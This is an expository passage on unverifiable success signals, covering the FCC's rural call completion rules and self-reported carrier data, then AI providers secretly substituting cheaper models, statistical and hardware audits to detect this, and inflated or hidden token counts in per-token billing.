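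Verizon asked the FCC to let carriers use a third intermediary for a small share of calls, such as 3%, without losing the safe harbour. On the one day it examined, in December 2013, only 0.1% of its traffic went to its overflow provider. This suggests that a carrier can usually manage without longer chains, although a single day's data cannot show what happens in a hurricane. The FCC refused because Verizon had not explained how one day's traffic justified 3% for all carriers.

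The register and the disclosure rules address part of the problem that a limit was meant to solve, because a first carrier must now be able to find out who is in its chain. They do less to reduce the incentive to keep adding cheaper intermediaries.

### Completion figures that carriers reported themselves

The FCC had first tried to solve the problem with data. Under its 2013 rules, first carriers had to record their calls to rural areas and report the totals every quarter, with unanswered calls sorted into "busy", "ring no answer" and "unassigned number". About 55 companies filed reports. FCC staff could calculate two rates from them, both excluding calls to unassigned numbers:

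answer rate = answered calls ÷ calls attempted

completion rate = (answered + busy + ring no answer) ÷ calls attempted

The completion rate looks like the better measure, since a call that rings in an empty house has still arrived. But it depends on signals from the carriers further down the chain. The FCC's *Rural Call Completion* (2017), a staff report on the first two years of data, warns that false signals could hide failures behind a high completion rate. An invented example with 100 calls shows how:

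| | Honest signals | Lost calls signalled as "ring no answer" |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 65 | 65 |
| Busy or ring no answer | 15 | 35 |
| Lost on the way | 20 | 0 |
| Answer rate | 65% | 65% |
| Completion rate | 80% | 100% |

Staff therefore relied mainly on the answer rate, which false ring tones do not change. However, a false "answered" signal would raise that rate, and the rate also falls when people ignore their phones.

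Between April 2015 and March 2017, the answer rate was 64.3% in rural areas and 68.8% elsewhere. Carriers had not categorized 21.1% of rural calls and 19.2% of calls elsewhere, and the 4.5-point gap in answer rates is small next to those shares. Thirty-two carriers did worse in rural areas and 25 did better. Staff took this as a sign that the problem might lie more with particular carriers than with the whole system.

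They also warned against firm conclusions because carriers sorted their calls in different ways. Most could not separate out automatically dialled calls, which people often don't answer, and some included traffic they carried for other companies. Two of the largest had stopped reporting after August 2016, as the safe harbour allowed. Even accurate reports would have shown problems only weeks or months after they happened.

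FCC staff suggested replacing the data rules with more direct duties. The FCC ended the reports in 2018, and in 2019 it decided that carriers could stop keeping the records a year after the new standards for intermediaries took effect. It argued that neither the FCC nor the carriers used the data, that better data would cost too much to collect, and that carriers should spend the money on completing calls. Rural answer rates also had not improved during the two years of reporting.

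That last argument relies on the same unreliable figures, which weakens it. NTCA, which represents rural telephone companies, wanted carriers to keep their records until the FCC had shown that the new rules worked. It also feared that if the record-keeping requirement ended, fewer carriers would bother to qualify for the safe harbour, and chains would grow longer again. The FCC answered that carriers with good records were unlikely to risk breaking the rules, and that NTCA had no evidence they would.

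The FCC had good reasons to distrust the numbers, but it also turned down several ways of checking carriers from outside:

- **Audits.** California's utilities regulator suggested yearly certification or audits. The FCC thought the cost too high for an uncertain benefit.
- **Published procedures.** NTCA wanted carriers to file their monitoring procedures publicly. The FCC feared that this would expose commercial details, and said that it could demand the documents in an investigation.
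- **Test lines.** These are numbers at rural companies that answer automatically, so that carriers can check a route. The FCC encouraged them but did not make them compulsory. Verizon had found no correlation between test-line results and how well ordinary rural calls got through, and rural associations warned of false positives.

Test lines have the same weakness as any test phone whose number is known, and some can take only one call at a time, so Verizon's finding is not an argument against testing in general.

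In another dispute, the FCC did insist on being able to check what carriers told it. The carrier CenturyLink proposed exempting a separate class of service for marketing calls from the rules. The FCC refused, partly because nobody could verify how a carrier had classified its calls. A carrier could have moved its failed calls into the exempt class and reported excellent results for the rest.

### What survived deregulation, and whether it worked

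In 2025 the FCC began deleting rules it considered obsolete. The FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) repealed hundreds of them in an order of 30 September, but removed only two sections of the rural call rules. Section 64.2103 had required carriers to keep call records, and section 64.2107 had reduced that duty for carriers in the safe harbour. The full and reduced duties had both already expired.

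The deletions took effect on 15 June 2026. According to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Finds No Significant Adverse Comments on Direct Final Rule* (2026), only two parties commented, and the one that objected did so over carriers' financial reports. On 8 July 2026, the government's online edition of the federal code, eCFR's *Title 47*, still listed the rural call rules (sections 64.2101 to 64.2119) and the ban on false ringing (section 64.2201). The deletion order kept the duties to monitor, register and complete calls, and the safe harbour, which now has its own section, 64.2109.

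There is much less evidence that the rules worked. In 2018 the FCC told its staff to publish a review of the rules within two years, and in 2019 it told them to ask for public comment on the intermediaries' standards a year after those took effect. It is unclear whether either instruction led to published findings. The FCC (2021) still called rural call completion "a continuing problem", but it did so in a routine request to keep collecting contact details, which may have repeated older wording.

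Complaints give only a rough idea of the trend. NTCA's *Rural Call Completion, WC Docket No. 13-39* (2017), a record of a meeting at the FCC, mentions a "sudden uptick" in the few weeks shortly before the new rules but gives no numbers. Many people who miss a call never learn of it, and a caller who hears false ringing may not realise that the call failed. Carriers no longer have to keep standard records, so it would be hard to compare call completion before and after the rules.

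Even if more rural calls now get through, the monitoring rules may not be the reason. The charges for delivering calls were falling over the same period, and the FCC expected lower charges to be an especially effective remedy. In February 2026 the FCC opened a further round of changes with *Reforming Legacy Rules for an All IP Future Accelerating Network Modernization* (2026). A summary by the consultancy JSI describes a move to "bill-and-keep", in which carriers recover their costs from their own customers instead of charging each other for delivery. An intermediary would then have much less to gain from avoiding an expensive rural route, although the FCC cautioned in 2018 that such reforms were unlikely to remove every incentive to let calls fail.

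## Model providers that run a different model from the one sold

Model substitution means answering requests with a different or degraded model while charging for the advertised one. A company that sells access to an AI model can cut its costs this way, and the substitution is harder to notice than a dropped telephone call because a cheaper model also returns an answer, usually a plausible one. The reply includes a field naming the model that supposedly wrote it. This field is a success signal, but the company that gains from a false entry can fill it in as it likes.

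### From the buyer's program to the model

Suppose the company behind the clinic's scheduling agent rents a large language model. Its program connects to an API, an interface through which one program uses another, and each request takes a route like this:

1. The program sends a prompt (the text of the request), the name of a model and some settings to a reseller, also called a relay or gateway.
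2. The reseller chooses where to forward the request, sometimes to another reseller.
3. A host runs a model on its own computers. The host of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, is normally the developer or a cloud partner. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, the numbers that define it, so many hosts compete to run it.
4. The answer comes back along the same route, with the model's name and a count of tokens, the pieces of words that determine the price.

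*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that each connection is encrypted, but a reseller's relay decrypts the request before forwarding it. Encryption therefore does not stop the relay from picking another model, editing the instructions or rewriting the model name in the reply. If several relays handle a request, the answer may reveal a problem without showing which relay caused it.

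Buyers may not know who the suppliers are. Hosts often keep a prompt cache, a store of earlier work that lets them process the same text faster next time. According to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), measurements of 39 reseller endpoints (addresses where a service accepts requests) showed shared access to caches further up the chain. Resellers that looked separate apparently depended on the same suppliers, so a buyer who switches resellers may end up at the same host.

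The savings can be large even if the provider replaces few answers. For example, a provider that charges $8 per million tokens for a model that costs $6 to run earns $2. If it sends 10% of requests to a smaller model that costs $1, its average cost falls to $5.50 and its profit rises by 25%, to $2.50. The other 90% of answers still come from the advertised model, and a customer who gets a poor answer will probably blame that model.

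The substitute may also be an older release or a compressed version of the advertised model. Compression usually means quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory and often runs faster. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe a less sinister motive for substitution. A host with overloaded servers may send some requests to a different version of the model with spare capacity, though the buyer still doesn't get what the contract promised.

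### Honest hosts that give different answers

Comparing two hosts' replies to the same prompt word for word can't show whether one of them has substituted a different model. Language models normally pick each token at random, weighted by probability, so the same model gives different answers to the same prompt. Even with this randomness switched off, Cai and colleagues found that commercial services' answers to 100 prompts never exactly matched those from the same models on the researchers' own machines. Small differences in processors and software can change one token, which then changes everything after it.

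Hosts also change a model's answers without replacing the model when they set the temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely tokens, add penalties against repetition, or put standing instructions before the user's text. Even a missing space can look like fraud. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that an older test flagged one host's version of the Mistral model in every trial. The host was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, the test flagged the host in only 21% of trials.

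A sensitive enough test will flag almost every provider. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared providers that offered the same models and found a difference in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute these differences to compression and variations in low-level software.

Compression is the hardest case to classify. It may do little harm. Cai and colleagues found that a compressed version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 78.2% for the original. But the host keeps the money it saves, and the buyer may have a task on which the difference is larger. It is reasonable to classify compression by whether the host discloses it, since a buyer who knows about it can ask for a lower price or go elsewhere. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that hosted Meta's open-weight Llama models, and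 only two disclosed optimizations that altered the answers.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

For any prompt, a model gives every possible answer some probability. Auditors call this the model's distribution, and they ask whether a provider's answers could plausibly have come from the distribution of the claimed model. If the provider replaces a share *s* of the answers, the buyer receives a mixture:

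provider's answers = (1 − *s*) × claimed model + *s* × substitute

The audit tests the null hypothesis that *s* = 0. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the audit flags an honest provider. Power, the probability that it flags a provider that substitutes another model, depends on *s*, the substitute model and the number of answers examined.

A buyer needs to know both an audit's false-alarm rate and its power (the share of dishonest hosts it flags) to interpret a flag. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hosts substitute a different model, and an audit has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 33%. It would flag 33 of the dishonest hosts and 45 of the 900 honest ones, so most of the flagged hosts would be honest. With a power of 100%, the audit would flag all 100 dishonest hosts and the same number of honest ones.

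Honest hosts use different settings, so the null hypothesis should also cover more than one output distribution. If an auditor compares a host with a single reference copy, the test will flag unusual temperatures as well as substituted models. Allowing for every reasonable setting reduces these false alarms, but the auditor will miss more substitutions.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues designed their test for open-weight models, because the auditor needs a genuine copy to run locally. In their experiments it worked as follows:

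1. The auditor picks 100 prompts from real conversations between people and a chatbot, and sends each one to the provider once.
2. The local copy answers each prompt 100 times with the same settings. All answers stop after 30 tokens.
3. The auditor scores every answer. At each position, the local model ranks all possible next tokens by probability. If the answer contains the most likely token, the rank is 1, and if it contains the fiftieth most likely, the rank is 50. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
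4. The auditor finds the place of the provider's answer among the 100 local answers to the same prompt. An answer with a higher score than 97 of them gets the percentile 0.97. Chance decides ties.
5. The auditor checks whether the 100 percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the provider runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the local ones, so the percentiles should be uniform. A different model tends to choose tokens that the local copy finds unlikely, and its percentiles bunch together. To measure this, the auditor sorts the *n* percentiles from smallest to largest, calls them *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

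ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)²

With 100 prompts, perfectly evenly spread values would be 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on, and the sum measures how far the actual values are from these. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis that the model is genuine if a genuine model would produce a sum this large less than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over substitution shares from 0 to 100%. Average power was 0.39 to 0.64 for three models compressed to 4 bits per weight, and 0.05 to 0.13 for the 8-bit versions. The 8-bit results were hardly better than the false-alarm rate, so the test would usually miss mild compression.

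On live services, the test flagged a small Llama model in 96% of trials at the hosting company Nebius and 99% at Novita. It also flagged the researchers' own genuine copy in 9% of trials, nearly double the intended false-alarm rate, when only the type of processor had changed.

### API-TAIL and the 10% problem

The rank test assumes that the auditor knows the provider's settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for cases where the auditor does not. It distinguishes an unusual temperature from partial substitution by their effects on a batch of answers. An unusual temperature makes the whole batch a little more or less predictable, while partial substitution adds a few very odd answers to an otherwise normal batch.

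The auditor first sends 200 different prompts and runs the claimed model over each returned answer. The surprise of a token is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the claimed model gives it. The model's own probabilities also determine how much surprise to expect at each position and how much it should vary. Each answer then gets a score:

*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ √(sum of the variances)

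A score near 0 is typical of the claimed model, and a high positive score means the answer contains tokens that model would rarely choose.

Next, the auditor recalculates the scores at 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80 and keeps the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. If the host used a temperature of 0.5, this step finds roughly that value and removes its effect from the whole batch.

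Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. On an ideal bell curve, only about one answer in 740 would score that high. Honest hosts can exceed this rate, for example because they penalize repetition, so Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that at most 5% of honest audits exceeded, and they used the highest of these counts as the threshold. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, the threshold was 7, so an audit raised a flag when at least 8 of its 200 answers scored above 3.

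The researchers checked false alarms on 26 live endpoints for Qwen and for Google's Gemma-4-31B, and no endpoint had a rate above 6.9%. They had classed these endpoints as honest based on documentation and a short probe, so the set could include a host that lied about its model. However, frequent substitution by an easily detectable model would have caused frequent flags.

To measure power, they mixed real answers from substitute models into answers from the genuine one:

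| Model sold and type of answer | Substitute | Highest false-alarm rate | Power at 5% substituted | At 10% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | Previous release, outside host | 3.5% | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen, long | Previous release, outside host | 0.2% | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen, long | Previous release, developer's platform | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma, short | Smaller relative | 0.3% | 29% | 89% | 100% |
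| Gemma, long | Smaller relative | 6.9% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

When 10% of answers come from the substitute, a sample of 200 includes only about 20 of them, and the audit succeeds only if enough of those 20 look odd. Models from other families were easy to detect. Over all 16 combinations of substitute and test, median power at 10% was 99%. The previous release of the same model was the hardest to detect, and one version of it was almost undetectable in long answers. Doubling the sample to 400 raised power from 33% to 62% in the first row but did not raise it in the third.

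Under the same broad definition of honesty, the rank test had no power to detect substitution in 10% of 200 requests. A different temperature shifts every percentile. If the threshold is set beyond all such shifts so that honest hosts pass, 20 unusual answers can't move the result past it. The test's power therefore depends heavily on which hosts the auditor counts as honest. This result may not apply to the rank test in general, because Mei and colleagues adapted it and its inventors designed it for known settings.

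The broad definition is hard to avoid, though. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties and similar settings out of the legitimate configurations, their audit flagged Qwen's own developer in 27% of short-answer tests. Even with the full set, it flagged 79% of short-answer tests and 99% of long-answer tests for one host that openly added its own standing instructions. An auditor should therefore read a host's documentation before accusing it.

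An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes of processor time, so an auditor can repeat it every month. However, the auditor needs the model's weights.

### Closed models need a different reference

Buyers of GPT or Claude models don't have the weights, so they have to compare a reseller's outputs with those of the developer's official API. Wu and colleagues did this for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each, they chose 25 questions that the real model usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times.

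Before testing any resellers, the researchers checked the method on artificial mixtures of answers from different models. When 10% of the supposed Opus answers came from one of two weak substitutes, the test flagged about 94% of the mixtures. For Astra, it flagged around 50%. When the substitute was GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family as Astra, the test never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 4% of the time. These rates are probably optimistic, since the researchers had picked the questions with the same substitutes in mind.

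Zhang, Zhang and Qin ask for something less meaningful, such as a random digit or a short string of coin flips. Models are bad at randomness, and each is bad in its own way. Their method, IRIS, can also estimate how much of the traffic a provider has replaced. The auditor measures how often an answer looks untypical when it comes from the genuine model (*a*), from the substitute (*q*) and from the provider (*f*). The estimated share is then

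*s* = (*f* − *a*) ÷ (*q* − *a*)

For a buyer who wants a refund, an estimate of the share of answers replaced is more useful than a flag that some were. If 5% of the genuine model's answers, 60% of the substitute's answers and 16% of the provider's answers look untypical, the provider has replaced about 20% of its answers. For known substitutes, the estimates came within four percentage points of the true share. When 30% of answers were replaced, the method detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, for pairs of models that it could tell apart well enough.

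### What audits of commercial services found

Several groups have tested services that buyers use. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, examined ten gateways. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 "shadow APIs" that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested three popular ones in detail. Shadow APIs resell closed models in regions where the developers don't offer them, and do not document where their answers come from.

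| Study | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, summer 2024 | 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies | 11 differed from Meta's published weights |
| Zhang and colleagues, late 2025 | 24 endpoints at three shadow APIs | 11 matched a different model, and 3 more matched the right one poorly |
| Lin and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5 at nine gateways | At three, fewer than half of the answers matched GPT-5, compared with 97% at the official API |
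| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | Astra, Opus 5 or both at 20 relays | 9 relays differed from the official service on at least one model |

None of these samples is random, so the table does not show how common substitution is in the market. A failure also does not always mean that the provider swapped the model.

To allow for mild compression, Gao and colleagues failed an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of the published weights at both of two common levels of precision. Perplexity failed every test, but they noticed that its answers were less varied than the reference model's. A host that used a lower temperature than requested could produce the same pattern.

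Lin and colleagues trained software to recognize 24 models from their official answers. When tested on five models it had never encountered, the software misidentified none of them as a known model. Lin and colleagues also searched the gateways' documentation for disclosures and found none. However, the software relied on features such as the length and layout of the reasoning, which a gateway could alter by adding instructions. Lin and colleagues say only that the gateways may have used other models.

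Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap, a tool that asks a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with profiles of known models. To measure its error rate, they set up three honest endpoints and three that substituted a different model. The tool wrongly flagged the honest endpoints in 3% of tests and missed the substitutes in 5%. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one failure, but the study found 11. The honest endpoints ran on a local test system, however, and real resellers with unusual settings might cause more false alarms.

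The kind of mismatch is better evidence than the count. Two of the shadow APIs sold GPT-5 but returned answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of the two charged OpenAI's full price. Cost-cutting would produce this pattern. In four of the 11 failures, however, the answers matched a larger or newer model than the one sold, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Either the tool misidentified those models or the resellers had a reason other than saving money, such as perhaps having only one of the two models available.

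A service can also pass the fingerprint test and still deliver much worse answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 84% through the official API but about 37% through each of the three resellers, although its fingerprint matched at all of them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model but disabled or reduced its thinking, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

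One reseller's GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The two models score within two points of each other on a hard science test, so a buyer who tried only science questions would not notice the substitution. On competition mathematics, they score 14% and 3% respectively.

Wu and colleagues collected fresh official answers alongside the relays' answers and hid the source from the people who reviewed them. They also compared two batches of official answers in 1,000 simulations per model, and the test flagged none. They repeated the study 11 to 18 days later. The worst relay answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly in the first round, compared with 100% for the official API, and the gap was almost the same in the second. But seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model gained or lost a flag between rounds. One relay matched Astra in the first round and fell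 25 percentage points short in the second.

The researchers did not run the same test comparing the official service with itself, so they can't say how many of those changes happened by chance. They also could not rule out altered instructions or cached answers, and they describe the flagged relays as inconsistent rather than fraudulent.

A low price is at best a weak sign that a provider is running a different model from the one sold. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, but only two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would arise about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no link between a shadow API's price and its loss of accuracy, and concluded that a higher price offers no protection. With only 24 endpoints, they could easily have missed a moderate link.

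### When the provider recognizes the audit

All of these methods assume that the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. A provider that recognizes the auditor can send the auditor's prompts to the genuine model and everyone else's to the cheaper one, much as carriers can treat known test phones differently. A prompt reveals more about the sender than a phone number does, because the provider reads all of it.

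A provider can easily recognize published exam questions and questions about the model's identity. Some older tests repeat each prompt ten times, which few customers do. A request for random digits also looks unusual. The rank test and API-TAIL avoid much of this risk of detection by using ordinary prompts and sending each one only once. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

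A buyer can also audit old traffic. API-TAIL needs only prompts, answers and the weights, so a company could draw 200 requests at random from last month's records and score the answers it received. The provider could not have singled out those requests, because they were chosen only afterward. The auditor would have to calibrate the threshold on similar prompts. A provider could still treat some customers better than others, but to pass this audit it would have to run the model it sold for this customer all the time.

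With closed models, the buyer can send a random sample of past prompts to the official API and compare the answers with the reseller's, as long as the official model has not changed since. If the buyer uses the reseller because the official API is unavailable in its country, someone in a country with access has to run the comparison.

Auditors should also keep their test questions private, replace them often and test at irregular times. Passing one test is weak evidence that a provider will pass next month, as the changes in Wu and colleagues' second round suggest. For the same reason, the "model verification passed" badges that Zhang and colleagues saw on some resellers' pricing pages deserve little trust unless an outsider keeps running unannounced tests.

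### Attestation by secure hardware

Some checks don't depend on the wording of the answers, but they need the provider's cooperation, so the provider can refuse them.

Attestation uses a secure area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner should not be able to alter. When the host loads the model there, the hardware calculates a hash and signs it with a key built into the chip. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software or weights. The buyer compares it with the published hash for the advertised model. If the two match, and the buyer's connection ends inside the secure area, the buyer has strong evidence that the right program and weights produced the answer.

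This protection slows the model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor with and without it. With a single request, the protected model produced 15% fewer tokens per second. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to commercial use, the reduction was under 3%, although the wait for the first token grew by 16%.

The buyer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone has to confirm that the published code belongs to the advertised model. For a closed model, only the developer or an auditor with access to the weights can do that. The code also covers only what the host includes in it, so a genuine model may still give poor answers if the host adds hidden instructions outside the measured program.

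A reseller between the buyer and the host can also alter an answer after the secure hardware has produced it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the reseller's forwarding software in secure hardware as well. The buyer's program sends a request only after checking the software's code to confirm that it forwards data unchanged. This protects the request and the answer as they pass through the reseller, but the buyer needs separate evidence about what the host runs.

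### Fingerprints of a model's internal values

As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of internal numbers that depend on its weights. A host can attach a compact summary of some of these numbers to each answer. A checker with the same weights then runs the model once over the prompt and answer and compares the results with the summary. The checker has to allow for small differences because processors vary slightly in their arithmetic.

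A match is evidence that somebody ran the claimed model, or one very close to it, over this text, but it does not prove that the model wrote the text. A host could have a cheaper model write the answer and then have the claimed model read it once, which takes less computation than writing it. To detect this, the checker can also test how the tokens were chosen. In Wu and colleagues' Token-DiFR method, the host and the checker share the seed of the random number generator, so the checker can compare the host's tokens with those that a trusted copy of the model would choose.

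The host does little extra work, since it calculates the internal values anyway. The checker has to process each answer once. API-TAIL does something similar, running the claimed model over 200 answers in two to eight minutes, so a checker that samples one answer in a hundred would add little to the cost of the service. Buyers of closed models can't do this themselves because they don't have the weights, but the developer could check its cloud partners this way or give an outside auditor access.

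### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a host prove a statement about a calculation without revealing secret numbers used in it, in this case the model's weights. The host publishes a commitment, a code that binds it to one set of weights. With each answer, it then supplies a proof that the committed model produces that output from the given prompt. The buyer can verify the proof without trusting a chipmaker.

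Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Researchers have since built systems specifically for language models, but Cai and colleagues still described the overhead as substantial in 2025. The method is therefore better suited to checking an occasional disputed answer than millions of routine ones.

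A buyer can't tell from a valid proof alone which model the host committed to. If the weights are secret, the host could commit to a small model and call it a large one, unless the developer or an auditor vouches for the commitment. The proof must also cover the buyer's exact prompt, or a reseller could add instructions and pass on a valid proof for the altered request.

None of these methods checks the work itself. If the clinic's scheduling agent runs on an attested model, the certificate can show which weights produced the sentence "all 200 patients know", but not whether that sentence is true.

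## Token counts that buyers cannot check

A provider that runs the model it advertises can still overcharge by overstating how much text the model processed. Most providers charge a fixed price per token and send each answer with a usage record that lists the number of tokens. That number is a success signal because it is the provider's claim about how much work the model did, and it determines the payment. The provider writes the record and earns more when the number is higher.

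### One answer, two bills

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly joining pairs that often occur together. The vocabulary therefore contains both long pieces and the shorter pieces inside them, so most words can be split in several ways.

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that names Damascus as the world's oldest city. Suppose a quiz app receives this one-word answer a million times and pays $10 per million output tokens:

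| Reported split | Tokens per answer | Bill for a million answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dam · ascus | 2 | $20 |
| Da · ma · s · cus | 4 | $40 |

The app displays the same word whichever way it is split into tokens. If the model produced the first split and the provider reported the second, the buyer could not tell from the text.

But an unusual split doesn't prove dishonesty. In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) found that models often split the same text in different ways, even in response to the same prompt, and particularly in languages other than English. Two customers of an honest provider can therefore pay different amounts for identical answers.

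### Why a price per token rewards a false count

Artola Velasco and colleagues treat the buyer as the principal and the provider as the contractor. The provider sees the tokens the model generated, while the buyer sees only the tokens the provider reports. The buyer values the text, however the provider splits it. The provider's profit on an answer is

profit = price of the reported tokens − cost of generating the answer − cost of preparing the report

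The cost of generating an answer depends on the tokens the model actually generates, so reporting more tokens raises the bill but not the cost. If the quiz app's provider spends $8 per million tokens, it earns $4 on the honest bill of $20 and $24 on the false bill of $40. Splitting tokens in the report takes almost no computation.

Competition can make this worse. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens. A rival could offer the same model at $5 per million and report twice as many tokens for each answer. It would collect as much per answer as the honest provider, but buyers who compare price lists would think it cost half as much.

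### How far transparency helps

One remedy is to make providers disclose the probabilities the model gave to each possible next token. Many providers use top-p sampling, which limits the model to the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of *p*. If "Da" was not among those tokens, the model could not have begun its answer with it, and the buyer would have grounds to dispute the bill.

This makes cheating harder. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that could pass such a check is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But a dishonest provider only needs a longer split that passes, and the researchers wrote a program to look for one. They tried it on answers to 600 prompts from a public chatbot site. With a small Llama model at a temperature of 1.3, it could raise the bill by as much as 11.2% when *p* was 0.99, 1.8% at 0.95 and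 0.28% at 0.90. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of running the program over a wide range of profit margins.

The program worked at temperatures above 1, which are more common in creative writing than in routine business tasks. A strict sampling limit therefore leaves little to gain from this method, although a better one might do more. The check also depends on accurate probabilities, which the provider supplies too. Providers of closed models have a further reason to refuse to share these probabilities, because competitors could use them to learn how a model works.

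### Charging by the character

The alternative is a price that gives the provider nothing to gain from a false split. If two splits of the same text had different prices, a provider could profit by reporting the more expensive one, so the price must depend only on the text. Artola Velasco and colleagues consider prices that add up token by token, and they assume that every single character is also a token. "Dam" must then cost the same as "D", "a" and "m" reported separately. The same reasoning applies to every token, so the price of a text has to be

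price = sum over all characters of (number of occurrences × price of that character)

If all characters cost the same, this is simply a price per character, which anyone can check by counting.

The proof that no other price removes the incentive to misreport tokens covers only prices that add up token by token. A flat fee per answer would also remove that incentive, but it would reward short answers. A contract could instead charge for the standard split of the text, regardless of how the model split it, and a buyer with the tokenizer could recalculate the bill. Chatzi and colleagues propose restricting the model to standard splits, which they found had little effect on its performance or speed.

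A provider can switch to a price per character by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At four characters per token, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters, and a million copies of "Damascus" (eight characters, or two tokens, each) cost $20 under either price.

The provider's average margin stays the same, but its margin now varies from answer to answer because the provider's costs still depend on tokens. If a language averages two characters per token, a million tokens cost $8 to generate and bring in $5. In the experiments, the provider still made a profit on 92.4% of the small Llama model's answers when the original margin was 20%, and on 94.1% when it was 60%. The losses came from answers with few characters per token, such as those to non-English prompts. Providers might charge more for those languages, but they would also gain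 from developing tokenizers that handle them better.

Per-character pricing also depends on the provider not altering the text. It does not stop a provider from making the model wordier.

### Auditing the count for visible text

If the price per token stays, an auditor can test whether the reported counts are too high on average. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test for an auditor who knows the model's next-token probabilities, either because the weights are public or because a regulator requires access. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model uses on average to write exactly that text, and subtracts this estimate from the reported count. The auditor then updates a running score, which starts at 1:

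new score = old score × (1 + *λ* × excess tokens)

The number *λ* determines how strongly each answer affects the score. If the provider is honest, the excess averages zero, so the score does not grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever passing 20. The auditor therefore flags any provider whose score passes 20. If *λ* is 0.02 and every report contains five excess tokens, the score grows by 10% per answer and passes 20 after 32 answers.

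In experiments with several ways of misreporting, the test flagged the dishonest provider within about 70 answers. The auditor can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without choosing a sample size in advance.

### Reasoning that buyers pay for but never see

Neither a price per character nor this test works if the text is hidden. Providers such as OpenAI and Google return only a summary of a model's reasoning, partly to keep competitors from training on it, but charge for every token of the full reasoning. These tokens "are billed as output tokens", according to OpenAI documentation quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025). In a sample call, the model used 2,624 tokens for reasoning and 326 for the answer, so the customer could read only 11% of the output it paid for.

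*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a single benchmark run of OpenAI's o3 model that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. Overstating the token count by 10% would have added almost $6,700 to the bill without changing the answers.

According to *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025), an audit should establish that the number of hidden tokens is reasonable and that they contributed to the answer, without access to the full reasoning. Sun and colleagues' CoIn method attempts both, with a trusted outside auditor:

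1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks. Using a model that the auditor has chosen, it converts each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It combines hashes of the embeddings into a single code, which commits it to the whole set, and gives this code to the auditor.
3. The customer picks tokens at random, and the provider has to prove to the auditor that each one belongs to the set.
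4. A small neural network judges whether the tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer.

In tests, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated token counts, but only 40.1% when forged tokens made up 10% of the count. A provider that inflates its counts modestly would therefore usually pass a single audit.

PALACE, the method in *Predictive Auditing*, needs less from the provider during an audit. It trains a model to estimate the length of the reasoning from the question and the answer, and flags reported lengths that are far from the estimate. But the provider's model can reach the same answer with short or long reasoning, so the auditor has to tolerate large differences between the reported and estimated lengths.

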